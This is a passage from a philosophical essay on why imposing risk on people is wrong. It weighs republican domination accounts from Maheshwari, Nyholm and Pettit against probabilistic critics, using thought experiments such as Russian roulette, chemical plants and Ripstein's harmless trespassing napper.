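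The sleeper can't base his complaint on burdens like these, since he never found out what his friend had done. Many of them are also ordinary losses of money and opportunity, which a theory based on harm could cover without reference to power. Throwing rocks at a car is also not a way to ingratiate yourself with anyone.

The burden that best supports the domination account is a narrower one, the need to please whoever controls the risk. A cleaner whose supervisor decides whether she works on a hazardous floor has a reason to laugh at his jokes. If the danger came from mould that nobody controlled, she would have to be careful, but she wouldn't have to be nice to anyone.

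### Having the power, using it and creating dependence

The domination account brings together having power over someone, exercising that power, and making her dependent in a new way, though these can occur separately. Suppose a contractor has the power all year to send a cleaner into a contaminated office without telling her, and one night he uses it. By doing so he may also make her dependent on him in a new way, because she now needs him to tell her which rooms were contaminated, or to pay her while she waits for a test result.

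Maheshwari and Nyholm's definition covers using the power and creating the dependence, but much of their argument is about having the power. They say that what matters is someone's capacity to interfere with your options, whether or not the risk materialises. However, the contractor has that capacity before he puts anyone at risk.

The contractor's power over the cleaners can't be what makes his act wrong, because he has the same power on the nights when he warns everybody. If the cleaners complain about that power, they are objecting to the arrangement rather than to the act. Sending one of them upstairs didn't increase his power over her, so he could even say, as an excuse of sorts, that they were already at his mercy and would have stayed there whatever he did.

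Using the power is a more promising candidate for the wrong. But suppose the contractor hears about an infection and moves all the cleaners to a safer building without consulting anyone. He has used the same power over the same people, just as unilaterally. They might think he should have asked, but they have nothing like Ms Carrion's complaint. The obvious difference is that her employers exposed her to a dangerous disease, while this contractor protected his cleaners from one.

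A republican can reply that moving people to safety isn't interference in Pettit's sense, or at least that giving them a safer place to work isn't. The wrong would then lie in uncontrolled interference, not in every use of uncontrolled power. This seems right, but it means that the danger explains much of why imposing the risk is wrong.

To see what the lack of control contributes, we must hold the danger constant. Suppose two cleaners enter equally contaminated offices and learn about the virus only afterwards. One works under an agreement that lets a safety representative elected by the cleaners veto any assignment, and the representative did not veto this one. The other has no such representative. The second cleaner seems to have a further grievance, but if the disease could have killed both of them, it is hard to believe that that grievance is her main one.

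If using the power also creates a new dependence, the act is a source of domination. That would explain why the act, and not only the arrangement that made it possible, is wrong. It is an open question how often using the power creates a new dependence.

### The chicken and the egg

Maheshwari and Nyholm consider a version of this difficulty, which they call the chicken and the egg problem. Many republicans think that employers already dominate their workers because of the workplace hierarchy and the workers' weak economic position. If so, exposing Ms Carrion to the virus may be just another act by a dominating employer. The exposure would then be wrong only because the relationship was already wrong, and risk would have no special part in the explanation.

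They reply that domination comes in degrees and can affect some parts of a person's life but not others. By imposing a risk on a worker, an employer can strengthen his existing domination of her or extend it to a new area. An employer who used to control only a cleaner's paid hours may come to control whether her workplace damages her health. In either case, they think, imposing the risk is a distinct wrong and not merely a symptom of the relationship.

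This describes the cars in Chandler well. Google presumably had no particular power over whether children there got home safely before the tests, but it gained that power once its cars were on the road.

The reply is less convincing about the cleaners. If the contractors could send Ms Carrion into a contaminated office without her knowledge, they already had power over her health. Sending her in demonstrated that power but didn't obviously increase it. It might have increased it indirectly, because people who get away with something learn that they can, and their victims learn that complaining is pointless. But that depends on what happens afterwards. If a newspaper printed the story and the contractors had to start telling cleaners which rooms were contaminated, they would end up with less power than before, but exposing her would still have been just as wrong.

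Maheshwari and Nyholm also say that Ms Carrion's employers dominate her partly because they have uncontrolled power over the risks she faces. This is plausible, and it shows that risk is an important part of such relationships. A boss who can endanger his workers dominates them more than one who can only shout at them. But this is again a point about having the power, so it doesn't explain what was wrong with using it.

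### A boulder and a stranger

When someone imposes a risk on a stranger, no earlier relationship between them can explain why it is wrong. Suppose a tourist on a clifftop sees a man walking on the beach below and rolls a boulder over the edge for fun. It lands a few metres from the man, who is wearing headphones and doesn't notice. The tourist flies home that evening and the two never meet.

Maheshwari and Nyholm don't think domination requires a lasting relationship. They say a terrorist can dominate people without endangering them repeatedly, and they discuss a gunman who stops a passer-by and demands his money or his life. They also allow that a single episode may be too slight to count as domination, and may only leave someone vulnerable to it later. Laborde denies that a mugger dominates his victim where the law is effective, so she would presumably also deny that the tourist dominates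 the walker.

Even if the gunman dominates the passer-by, the tourist's case is different. While the gunman is pointing his pistol, the passer-by's survival depends on what the gunman decides next. The tourist's power over the walker is greatest just before he pushes the boulder. Once it is falling, he can't stop it, and the walker's safety depends on the boulder. Pushing it therefore doesn't make the walker dependent on the tourist and, if anything, ends the dependence.

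The same is true of Russian roulette. The sleeper is in his friend's power while his friend holds the gun to his head and could still put it down. Once the friend pulls the trigger, the outcome depends on whether there is a bullet in the chamber, which he controls no more than the sleeper does. So if the act were wrong because it put the sleeper in his friend's power, holding the gun would be wrong and pulling the trigger would not make the act any worse. But pulling the trigger adds a one-in-six chance of death, which most people would mention first in explaining why the act is wrong.

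Maheshwari and Nyholm's best answer is probably that pulling the trigger turns a power to interfere into actual interference, which is worse when the victim has no control over it. On this view, the friend's power makes worse an act that is already wrong because it could kill someone. Power also explains a complaint that the danger of the shot can't explain as easily. If the friend had stood over the sleeper with the gun, decided not to fire and gone home, whether the sleeper lived would still have been up to his friend during those minutes.

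### Babies and a sleeping dog

Some victims of risk could never have had republican freedom. Maheshwari and Nyholm discuss the Chinese researcher He Jiankui, who claimed in 2018 to have edited the genes of two healthy embryos, which became the baby girls Lulu and Nana, to make them resistant to HIV. The ethicist Julian Savulescu called the experiment monstrous and "genetic Russian Roulette", because gene editing was still experimental and could cause mutations leading to cancer. Savulescu thought it might be worth trying on embryos that would otherwise certainly die, but these embryos were healthy.

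Two simpler cases are a parent who smokes in a small flat with the children at home, and someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping pet dog. All of these acts seem wrong. But, as Maheshwari and Nyholm note, Pettit presents his account as one of how to treat other adults. Babies are almost completely subject to other people's power, and they need to be. Nobody could give a baby control over its parents, so its lack of control can't be what makes smoking next to the cot wrong. A republican could say that someone else should check the parents' power on the baby's behalf, but that would be a different theory from one about the baby's own control.

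Maheshwari and Nyholm offer two replies without choosing between them. The first is that a more general principle, such as one against disregarding others' serious interests, may explain why all wrongful risk impositions are wrong. Domination would then be one form of that wrong. The second is that there may be no single explanation. Exposing an adult to danger may be wrong because it makes her unfree, while exposing a baby may be wrong because it breaches a duty of care. Either way, they say, domination could be among the most important complaints in a large class of cases.

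Both replies are reasonable, but they make domination less important to the original example. Suppose the friend comes back the next night and plays Russian roulette on a baby asleep in the next room. Few people would think this less bad than doing it to an adult. If the baby's interest in staying alive is enough to explain why the act is so wrong, the sleeper's should be enough too. Domination would add a complaint that the sleeper could make and the baby could not, namely that the friend had decided something that was the sleeper's to decide.

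### Maheshwari's later view

Maheshwari, who co-wrote the joint paper, also wrote the closest thing to a published reply to it. In her 2024 paper, she calls the domination account isolationist because it explains the wrong of risking someone's life without appealing to the wrongness of killing. The motive for isolationism is understandable. The victim didn't die, so isolationists want to base his complaint on something that actually happened.

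She calls her own, simpler explanation unificationism. On this view, the wrongness of killing *grounds* the wrongness of risking it. One fact grounds another when the second holds in virtue of the first but isn't caused by it. Killing is wrong in general, whether or not anyone dies in a particular case, so the explanation still holds when the risk happens to kill no one.

Maheshwari argues against theories on which risk is a harm by using risks that exist only relative to someone's beliefs or evidence. Suppose the friend's revolver was empty, though he had good reason to think there was a bullet in it. Most people would still say that he acted wrongly when he pulled the trigger, yet an empty gun has no tangible effect on the victim. Such risks are also hard for the domination account to explain. Pettit counts only capacities that are ready for use, and an empty revolver doesn't give the friend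 a capacity to shoot anyone. He could still have smothered the sleeper with a pillow, but so could any friend who came into the room, so that capacity doesn't explain why pulling the trigger was wrong.

Maheshwari thinks isolationist accounts are compatible with her own approach, and that a complete theory of wrongful risking would often include reasons of both kinds. The domination account is more plausible as part of such a theory than as a full explanation of why imposing risk is wrong.

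It is less clear how much weight the complaint about power should carry. In one passage Maheshwari and Nyholm say that any imposition that establishes or forms part of a dominating relationship is likely to be impermissible, whatever its benefits. That is hard to reconcile with their view that the benefits of driving, or of playing frisbee in a park, can outweigh the complaint. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if and only if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Maheshwari and Nyholm add that the system must not involve domination. Taken strictly, this condition would rule out almost every road and workplace, since hardly any is entirely free of uncontrolled power. It is easier to accept if it means that people should have a say in the risks they face, as well as compensation, and that the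 case for giving them a say gets stronger as the danger grows.

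## Low probabilities, everyday risks and the worry that everyone dominates everyone

If hardly any road or workplace is free of uncontrolled power, then either domination is nearly everywhere or Pettit's definition of it is too broad. Some critics think he is wrong to count power that its holder will almost certainly never use. Others argue that once such power counts, nobody could ever be free, because a few people could always band together against anyone. The natural reply is that they probably won't, but Pettit seems unable to give it because he counts power even when its use is very unlikely.

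### The chance of interference

Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson, Ian Carter, and Matthew Kramer all defend versions of the view that people are unfree in proportion to how likely interference is. This view can explain much of what Pettit says about masters and husbands. Goldwater quotes Carter's point that dominated people are less free even when nobody interferes with them, because interference is always more probable for them, other things being equal. Laborde notes that Carter and Kramer, like Ferretti, also count lost combinations of options, such as criticising a landlord and keeping one's room. On this view, power matters only because of what it makes likely.

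Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, deny that republicans neglect probability. They want protections that would make interference as unlikely as possible if the powerful person turned hostile, however unlikely he is to do so. The chance of interference is the chance that someone will want to interfere multiplied by the chance that he will succeed if he wants to. Suppose one landlord has a one-in-ten chance of wanting to throw his lodger out unfairly, but the courts would stop him 999 times in 1,000. Another has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of wanting to, but nothing would stop him. Each lodger has a 1-in-10,000 chance of eviction, so the critics have to call them equally free. Lovett and Pettit would say that the second lodger is less free, because her home depends on her landlord's goodwill.

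This makes the disagreement precise, but a critic can accept the arithmetic and still ask why it matters how easily a landlord could do something he will almost certainly never want to do.

### Two chemical plants

Suppose two chemical plants have 10,000 neighbours each. Plant A has a licence that caps the danger, and its neighbours can challenge how it operates and get decisions changed. It exposes each of them to a 1-in-100,000 risk of death each year, which makes one expected death a decade. Plant B, as its owner now runs it, is ten times safer. Each neighbour's yearly risk is 1 in 1,000,000, which makes one expected death a century. But no licence binds the owner, and he could switch to a cheaper process whenever he liked, raising each neighbour's yearly risk to 1 in 100 and the expected deaths to 100 a year.

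Let *p* be the chance that he switches in a given year, and assume the higher risk then lasts the whole year. Plant B's expected deaths are 0.01 × (1 − *p*) + 100 × *p*. This equals Plant A's 0.1 when *p* is 0.09 ÷ 99.99, or about 0.09 per cent.

| Yearly chance that B's owner raises the risk | Expected deaths at B | Expected deaths at A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 0.05% | 0.06 | 0.1 |
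| 0.09% | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1.01 | 0.1 |

Above 0.09 per cent, Plant B is worse in terms of both expected deaths and the complaint about power. Below that, it is worse only in terms of the complaint about power, so anyone who counts only expected deaths has to prefer it.

Some reasons for siding with the complaint about power are really about probability. The neighbours of Plant B have no good way of telling whether *p* is 0.01 per cent or 1 per cent, and the owner may not know either. If they think the two figures equally likely, they should expect about 0.5 deaths a year, five times as many as at Plant A. Carter could say all of this. People may also think it worse for 100 neighbours to die in one year than over many decades, but that also has nothing to do with who has power over them.

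To separate the owner's power from the risk, imagine a Plant C, where the danger comes from a hidden valve that nobody can reach. Each year the valve is as likely to fail as B's owner is to change the process, and the consequences would be the same, so the neighbours of B and C have identical prospects. Yet B's neighbours seem to have a further complaint. Like the cleaner whose supervisor assigns the hazardous floors, they have a reason to keep the owner happy. Even if he is so even-tempered that nobody bothers to humour him, one man is deciding whether 10,000 people will face a 1-in-100 chance of death, and they have no say in it.

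That is enough for a complaint, but it doesn't show that Plant B is worse overall. If *p* really is 0.01 per cent, replacing Plant B with Plant A would give the neighbours control but add 0.08 expected deaths a year, or eight a century. Few of them would want that. The complaint about power is a much better argument for putting Plant B under a licence like Plant A's, since capping the danger at its present level would cause no extra deaths and would probably prevent some. So when *p* is below 0.09 per cent, the power-based ranking seems right about which neighbours have the greater grievance against whoever runs their plant, but wrong about which plant it would be better to live beside. This distinction wouldn't matter if giving people control never led to more deaths. Where it does, defenders of the domination account need to say how many deaths control is worth, and Pettit's theory doesn't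 provide a figure.

### Three masters and a village well

The other objection, which Keith Dowding called the coalition problem, is about groups that, unlike the owner of Plant B, don't exist yet. Simpson imagines a slave with three masters. No master is strong enough to interfere with him alone, but any two could do it together. In one version, one master is ready to attack and the other two refuse to help. Simpson thinks each of those two plainly dominates the slave, since the slave would suffer if either changed his mind. In another version, all three are benevolent. Simpson argues that the slave is still dominated, because it still makes sense for him to flatter his masters and because only their goodwill restrains them, which Pettit says is never enough to prevent domination.

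Simpson's more realistic case is a Dalit, a member of the group that the caste system treats as untouchable, who is drawing water from a well that higher castes also use. He is strong and carries a knife, so he could fight off one attacker, but an angry Brahmin is looking for someone to join him in an attack. The Dalit's safety clearly depends on whether the bystanders join in. Now suppose that every villager has sincerely rejected caste, and the Dalit fetches his water without thinking about danger. Nothing except the villagers' own convictions prevents them from attacking him. The police could protect him, but they could also join the attack. If Pettit is right that convictions can't make a person free, the Dalit is as unfree as before, and so is everyone else who lives among other people.

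Simpson argues that republicans can't object that an unorganised crowd has no power, because they rely on such a crowd's power themselves. On Pettit's theory, a government dominates its citizens unless they could resist it if it went bad, and the citizens have no standing organisation for doing so. If they are nevertheless powerful enough to control the state, they are powerful enough to crush any one citizen. Kolodny reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks you would quite plausibly suffer encroachment if every other will, individual or collective, willed it.

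### What is possible for someone, and what might become possible

Pettit answers no. He distinguishes a possibility *for* an agent from the possibility *that* there will be such an agent. It is possible for the owner of Plant B to endanger his neighbours, because he is there and controls the process. It is possible that someone will one day buy the field beside Plant A and build another Plant B. People living near the field have reason to worry in proportion to how likely that is. Plant B's neighbours have the same sort of reason, since the owner might act, but they also have another, because they are already in his power. In an earlier reply to Goodin and Jackson, Pettit called his position bounded probabilism. Probability settles how much potential power should concern us, while actual power is objectionable however unlikely its holder is to use it.

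Whether this answers Simpson depends on whether a crowd is more like the owner or the field. Lovett and Pettit describe several ways people can do together what none could do alone. Consumers move prices without meaning to, and nobody would call them an agent. A company has procedures for making decisions across many situations, so it is an agent with a will of its own. People who organise a boycott fall in between, because they act together for one purpose. Lovett and Pettit follow Simpson in calling such a group a team. They accept that a team can dominate someone, but deny that people already dominate someone just because they could form a team.

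Lovett and Pettit give the example of a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Two people who live nearby would each like to attack her, but could do so only together. Lovett and Pettit say that the pair can't dominate her unless each knows that the other is willing, each knows that the other knows, and both can see a way of acting on it, such as a place to meet. In a reasonably healthy society the two will probably never find out about each other, because anyone who sounded out his neighbours about an attack would be taking a serious risk. By contrast, when a black customer walks into a café in the American South in the early twentieth century, all the white customers know that if one of them tells him to leave, the rest will back that person up. They dominate him even if they go on drinking their coffee, because they could throw him out if they wished.

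The same test helps with citizens and the state. In a healthy democracy, people who protest against an abuse of power can expect others to support them, and everybody knows this. Nobody can expect similar support for an attack on a random fellow citizen. So the people can be ready to resist the government without being ready to attack each other.

Kolodny objects that the would-be attackers' ignorance of each other is hardly an external check, and that this ignorance may not last. Pettit accepts that they may find each other, but he thinks this shows only that domination is likely to begin. His reply is consistent but has an odd result. If the two men learn that they both wanted to attack the jogger, the jogger becomes less free at that moment, even if neither man still wants to. Lovett and Pettit similarly allow that a slave whose masters could easily team up may have good reason to fear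 them before they dominate him.

The village well is a harder case for Lovett and Pettit than the park. The villagers know where the well is, and the older ones may remember how their neighbours once organised an attack. Any one villager is deterred from suggesting another attack because the rest would be horrified. This is an external check on that villager, but for the village as a whole it is only self-restraint. Lovett and Pettit can reply that the village as a whole isn't yet an agent, so the Dalit doesn't depend on any such agent's self-restraint. That seems right, but his freedom still depends on the moral convictions of his individual neighbours. Simpson himself concludes that freedom requires civic virtue, and on this point he and his critics end up fairly close.

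### Preferences that can be ignored

Even a single existing person could do terrible things if he wanted to enough. Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, use a simple game to explain why this doesn't always amount to domination. One player decides whether to intervene in what another player does. *v* is how much he wants to stop her, and *c* is how much he would lose by intervening. If he is rational, he intervenes when *v* is greater than *c*. Ingham and Lovett let *v* take any value, to represent all the ways his preferences might have been different. They count his power as sufficiently constrained if we can justifiably ignore every value that would lead him to intervene.

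Suppose a man could lock a woman in her house but would go to prison for many years. Only someone deranged would want to do it enough to accept that punishment, so the law constrains him enough. Ingham and Lovett also consider a stricter view on which no possible preference can be ignored. They reject it because it would make even friends who share a house dominate each other, and a political ideal should not be "hopelessly demanding". Similarly, they hold that a group is able to frustrate someone's choice only if its members would coordinate when each of them cared enough about the result. Most crowds would not, because caring about a shared aim isn't enough to overcome the obstacles to acting together.

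The model accounts well for the two plants. Plant A's operator would lose his licence and perhaps his liberty if he raised the risk, so he would need an extraordinarily strong desire to do it. Plant B's owner would lose nothing and save money, so an ordinary wish for profit would be enough. This owner happens not to have that wish, or not to act on it, but any sensible system of regulation has to allow for owners who want to make money.

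The difficulty is explaining why we can ignore some preferences. If we ignore the wish to imprison a housemate because hardly anyone has it, we are relying on probability again. One could answer that the relevant probability is how common a preference is among people who might occupy a position, not how likely the present occupant is to have it. This concedes something to Goodin and Jackson, but it still distinguishes Plant B's owner from a housemate. Greed may be as unlikely in this owner as derangement is in the housemate, but greed is far more common among owners than derangement is among housemates.

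### The mugger in the park

The example of a mugger is harder to dismiss than that of a deranged housemate, because muggers are common. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, uses it to pose a dilemma for Pettit. Suppose a gunman is in a park. If the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, he dominates everyone he could shoot, including a sunbather who hasn't noticed him. If he dominates only the person he is pointing the gun at, then domination seems to require interference after all. Pettit can exclude people the gunman hasn't seen, since domination requires him to know of his power over them, but Gädeke thinks this only narrows the problem.

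Gädeke solves this by looking at the society around the park. Where the police and courts are effective, the mugger has merely opportunistic power. He is dangerous, but he dominates nobody, since his power would vanish if a passer-by turned up. In a sexist society where people tolerate or even encourage the mugging of women, he dominates the women he has noticed, because he will get away with mugging them whoever turns up. He could shoot the men just as easily, but he doesn't dominate them, because he would be punished. Women he hasn't noticed are also worse off than the men. Gädeke calls their condition systemic domination, which is subjection to the norms that make women vulnerable, whether or not any particular man is in a position to exploit that vulnerability.

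Pettit, by contrast, still counts the mugger as dominating his victim. Gädeke's best argument against this is that no institution can abolish opportunistic power. If such power counts as domination, institutions can only make it less likely that people will suffer interference, which is all that Carter and Kramer asked for. But Pettit can reply by distinguishing between wanting to interfere and succeeding. Good policing discourages people from mugging and also makes mugging harder for those who aren't discouraged. A society that made mugging rare only by keeping potential muggers contented would have done less for freedom, even if the crime figures were the same.

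The disagreement matters much less for the neighbours of Plant B than for the sleeper and the careful driver. The owner's power lasts as long as he keeps the plant, and the law allows him to use it.

### Laws that work only for some people

In Laborde's terms, the slaveholder's power is full domination, while a mugger in a society with effective laws is a case of no domination. Between them she places contingent domination, which occurs where the law formally protects everyone but prejudice sometimes defeats it. A police officer who stops a young black man may or may not be able to rely on his colleagues to cover up an assault. A group of men who meet a woman in a London park at night may or may not find that they would support each other in harassing her. (Lovett and Pettit also describe the mugger's domination as contingent, but they mean that he has power only in that situation.)

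Laborde thinks probability matters to freedom only in these contingent cases. A slave may wonder what his master will want to do, but he knows his master could do it. The young man doesn't know whether the officer could get away with doing what he wants, and he is unfree in proportion to the probability that the officer could.

Suppose a third chemical plant has the same legal cap as Plant A, but inspectors in some districts look the other way. On Laborde's account, the neighbours' unfreedom depends on how likely their inspector is to do so, not on *p*, the chance that the owner will in fact raise the risk. Republicans can therefore admit probability here without giving up the claim that power matters. A critic could reply that full domination and no domination are only the cases where the owner's chance of impunity is close to one or close to zero. Laborde could probably accept that without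 much loss, because the probability would still be about what the owner could do rather than what he felt like doing.

That probability is often hard to determine. The chance that police will assault an average citizen is very low, but a young black man faces a different risk, and the group he belongs to can be described in countless ways, which statisticians call the reference class problem. Laborde therefore gives weight to what people in his position are warranted in believing, and she discusses "the talk", in which black American parents teach their children how to survive an encounter with the police. These beliefs must rest on evidence that other people could share and that is not false. Similarly, people who live downwind of a plant may know things about it that a figure for the whole district does not reflect.

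### A general with missiles

None of these replies resolves a case that Gerald Gaus put forward in 2003. In it, a former Soviet general in Ukraine during the 1990s maintains a battery of nuclear missiles as a hobby, out of nostalgia, and has no interest in firing them. Gaus thinks everyone was slightly less secure than they supposed, but he finds it absurd to say that everyone was also less free and became freer when the general gave up his missiles. Pettit can't reply that the general is merely a possible person, because he exists and knows he has the missiles.

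Some republicans answer that domination requires a social relationship in which people take account of each other when they decide what to do. Bryan (2021), in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, rejects this because people can depend on someone they have never heard of. Bryan accepts that the general made everyone less free, and treats the case as a sign that the institutions that should have protected them failed to keep track of the weapons and enforce the laws against owning them. On this view, distant threats are useful for finding such failures.

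This is more convincing than it first sounds. If the story came out, people would be angry, and learning that the general was a placid man wouldn't calm them much. They would want to know who had let him keep the missiles. Still, Bryan is willing to accept some very broad conclusions of this kind. Paul Sagar had argued against Pettit that OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, could raise prices for everyone in the world, and that it is implausible to say this makes everyone unfree. Bryan accepts that it does. The more people count as dominated, the less we learn from asking whether somebody is dominated, and the more we need to know how badly and by whom. Bryan also admits a drawback to protecting people against every distant threat. It would take a large body of fixed international rules, which would leave citizens with fewer decisions to make for themselves.

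### Frisbee, toast and driving

A woman reading in a park can't control the strangers who are throwing a frisbee near her. Maheshwari and Nyholm answer that the pleasure of the game outweighs any complaint she has. The philosopher David McCarthy holds a parallel view about rights. He thinks that imposing any risk, even by making toast, infringes other people's rights, but that there is often enough reason to make the infringement permissible. Smith finds it jarring that a wish for toast could outweigh somebody's right. It is at least as jarring to say that the frisbee players do to the woman, to a small degree, what slaveholders did to slaves, and that their fun makes up for it.

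A better reply is that the players don't dominate her. The worst they are likely to do is bruise her, which is too trivial to make her fail Pettit's eyeball test. She can also ask them to move, and most players would be embarrassed to refuse, so there is some check on their power.

This reply depends on the stakes being small, so it doesn't extend to cases where only the probability is small. Smith describes a man who picks one of 100,000 revolvers at random, knowing that only one chamber of one revolver is loaded, and fires it at someone's head. If each revolver has six chambers, the chance that he kills his victim is 1 in 600,000, which is lower than the yearly risk from Plant A. Yet no amount of pleasure would justify firing it. Small risks can also add up. In another of Smith's examples, taken from McCarthy, a man secretly dumps a chemical in a river, exposing each of a million people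 to a one-in-a-million risk. If the risks are independent, the chance that he harms somebody is over 60 per cent.

Driving can kill, so the reply about the frisbee doesn't work here. Some people would say that drivers have no complaint against each other because each imposes the same risk on the others. This reciprocity makes driving fairer but, as with the two drunk drivers, doesn't give anyone control. Gädeke mentions Andreas Schmidt's suggestion that giving people equal resources for deterring each other may produce mutual domination. Gädeke replies that a woman in a sexist society who buys a gun may still be dominated, but doesn't thereby come to dominate the man who threatens her. On either view, equal power to hurt each other doesn't make people free. Reciprocity also leaves out pedestrians and small children, who bear the risk from cars and impose hardly any in return. It is probably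 valuable mainly because people who both impose and bear a risk are more likely to agree to sensible limits on it.

The more promising reply is that those limits already exist. A driver needs a licence, must obey speed limits, and faces prison if he runs somebody over on purpose. In Ingham and Lovett's terms, only a driver with very strange preferences would swerve into oncoming traffic, particularly as he would probably die too. So the ability of every driver to kill every other doesn't show that they all dominate each other.

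The rules do less to prevent carelessness. A driver who glances at his phone risks a fine, but the risk is small, and he needs no strange preferences to do it. If the power to endanger people negligently can be dominating, as Maheshwari and Nyholm think, then ordinary drivers still have some dominating power. It seems reasonable to say that the benefits of driving outweigh this remaining power. That is easier to accept than the claim that they outweigh all the power drivers have over each other's lives, because the rules have already dealt with the worst of it.

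Shared rules can't be the whole answer, though. Smith imagines a society in which something like the game with the 100,000 revolvers is an established custom that people value, like the killing in Shirley Jackson's story *The Lottery*. Being a custom would make the game little better, if at all. A republican could object that the victims have no power to change it. But even if they could vote it out every year and never did, we could still object that it exposes people to death for nothing, which isn't an objection about power.

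With driving, where the benefits are real, who can change the rules matters more. The owner of Plant B also acts within the law, because the law lets him do as he likes. A cyclist in a town where the council listens only to motorists is subject to the same traffic laws as everyone else, but she may have little more control over the danger she faces than the plant owner's neighbours have over theirs.

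## Harmless trespass and whether it extends to risk

Suppose the council starts listening to cyclists and improves the traffic rules. On Pettit's theory, the cyclist now has much less to complain about. But if a driver breaks the new rules and misses her by an inch, she will probably think that he has wronged her, whatever she thinks of the council. Pettit's theory applies better to lasting power than to single acts by strangers. Ripstein's argument starts from a single act, in which a stranger sneaks into someone's house and takes a nap.

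### A nap in someone else's bed

In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), Ripstein imagines that he lets himself into your home while you are out and sleeps in your bed. He doesn't damage the lock. He brings his own sheets, wears a hairnet and leaves before you get back, so you never find out. Most people think he has still wronged you.

Ripstein uses the case against John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows society to use force against someone only to prevent harm to others. He thinks any plausible liberal would let the law punish the nap. Yet the nap is not harmful "on any plausible conception of harm", a phrase Edwards (2015) quotes in *Harm Principles*, which defends one version of Mill's view.

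Whether that is true depends on what harm is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* describes two influential definitions. For Joseph Raz, harming a person means diminishing their prospects, and the owner of the bed has the same prospects as before. For Joel Feinberg, it means wrongfully setting back their interests. Feinberg's definition is more promising for Mill's defenders because, as Edwards points out, even a trespass that the owner never notices can set back an interest in his sense. But if that interest is simply an interest in keeping people out, then calling the nap harmful adds nothing to calling it a trespass. The legal philosopher Antony Duff complains that stretching the definition of harm to cover such cases makes the harm principle vacuous.

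Trespass law also covers places much less intimate than bedrooms, so the privacy of a bedroom may not be the only reason the nap seems wrong. In *Dougherty v. Stepp*, an 1835 case in the casebook chapter *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms*, a man walked onto someone's unfenced land in North Carolina with a surveyor and measured part of it, without marking a tree or cutting a bush. The trial judge told the jury that this was no trespass, but the higher court held that every unauthorised entry is one, and that the damage affects only how much the owner can recover. The court added that the law infers some damage from any such entry, even if only trodden grass. Ripstein includes the hairnet in his example to rule out an appeal to such slight damage.

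### What sovereignty protects

Ripstein takes his alternative from Mill, who wrote, a few sentences after stating the harm principle, that "over his body and mind, the individual is sovereign". For Ripstein, a person is sovereign when she is the one who decides what to use her body and property for. His sovereignty principle allows the law to restrict people's conduct only to keep them independent of one another in this sense.

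There are two ways to violate a person's sovereignty. One is to use her powers, which include her body and her belongings, for your own ends. The napper does this, and so does a man who strokes a stranger's hair on a train. The other is to destroy her powers so that she can't use them, for example by breaking her arm or burning down her house. In *Private Wrongs* (2016), Ripstein bases his theory of tort law on this distinction. (Torts are wrongs for which one person can sue another, apart from breaches of contract.) Kornhauser (2016), an economic analyst of law who reviewed the book, explains that trespass and battery are wrongs of use for Ripstein, while careless car accidents are wrongs of damage.

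The principle also excludes many serious harms. If a better bakery opens across the street, the old baker may lose his business, but nobody has used or damaged his ovens. Ripstein's *Force and Freedom* (2009), which develops these ideas through Kant's political philosophy, treats freedom as a person's capacity to decide which ends to pursue with the means she has. On this view, other people can change her circumstances without wronging her, even if they leave her means useless for what she wanted.

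### Whether the nap refutes Mill

Edwards agrees that the napper wrongs the owner, but he doesn't think this refutes every harm principle. He compares two societies that are identical except that one prohibits all trespass and the other prohibits only harmful trespass. In the second, more people would probably attempt harmless trespass, and some would cause harm by mistake, perhaps by entering a house while the owner was home. Other people would spend money on locks or feel less able to enjoy being at home. So a law against harmless trespass would probably prevent harm, and a harm principle based on the effects of laws could allow it.

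Ripstein objects that this defence leaves out what the napper did to you. If the law forbids him to sleep in your bed only because other trespassers might frighten other owners, your own complaint is no part of the reason. Edwards replies that his principle is only that a wrong isn't enough to justify a criminal law unless the law will also prevent harm, and that it was never meant to explain why the nap is wrong. This seems a good reply, and it means that the argument about risk doesn't depend on how the argument about Mill is settled. The argument about risk requires only that the napper wrongs the owner, which Edwards accepts.

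A different worry is that without the harm principle, nothing will stop the law from punishing whatever most people think immoral, a position called legal moralism. Bird's *Harm versus sovereignty* (2007) replied to Ripstein, who answered in *Legal moralism and the harm principle* (2007). The sovereignty principle seems well protected against legal moralism in at least one respect. It permits laws only against conduct that interferes with other people's independence, so it rules out laws against consensual sex between adults, however much the neighbours disapprove. It sometimes restricts the law more than Edwards's principle does. Ripstein denies that the law may forbid conduct that interferes with nobody merely because forbidding it would make some other crime less likely. His view is awkward in the case of drunk driving, if a drunk driver who hits nobody has interfered with nobody.

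Edwards suggests that even a careful trespasser arguably creates a tiny risk of harm, and that a tiny risk can be unjustified if there is little to be said for taking it. If that were why the nap was wrong, using the nap to explain what is wrong with imposing risk would be circular. But we can imagine that the napper has just watched you board a flight to Australia and knows that the house is empty. He has still used your bed without asking, and you would still be annoyed if you found out.

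### A bet and a bonfire

The argument from trespass to risk goes like this:

1. The napper leaves you no worse off, but he wrongs you because he decides something that was yours to decide.
2. Someone who gambles with your life also decides something that was yours to decide.
3. So he wrongs you too, even if he leaves you no worse off.

The claim about gambling sounds almost obvious, but I think the word "gambles" makes it look better than it is.

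Suppose you keep £100 in a drawer. Your lodger takes it, bets it on a horse, wins, and puts £100 back before you notice. Ripstein's argument explains very well what is wrong with gambling with your money like this. Now suppose you keep the £100 in a shed, and your neighbour lights a bonfire beside it on a windy day, but the sparks happen to blow the other way. The neighbour may have given you the same chance of losing £100 as the lodger did, and he didn't ask you either. But he used only his own garden and matches, not your money or your shed.

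Most people who impose risks are like the neighbour. The drunk driver, for example, uses his own car on a public road. He does not need the careful driver for anything, and would be happier if the road were empty.

Some people who impose risks do use what belongs to their victims. The solvent from the factory gets into the villagers' wells, so the owners are in effect storing their waste on other people's land. The friend who plays Russian roulette comes into the sleeper's bedroom and may press the gun against his head. But in these cases the trespass has little to do with the danger. The villagers could make the same complaint about trespass if the factory had leaked a harmless dye, and so could the sleeper if his friend had come in and pressed a spoon against his head. Similarly, your lodger would have wronged you if he had taken the £100 only to show someone what the banknotes looked like.

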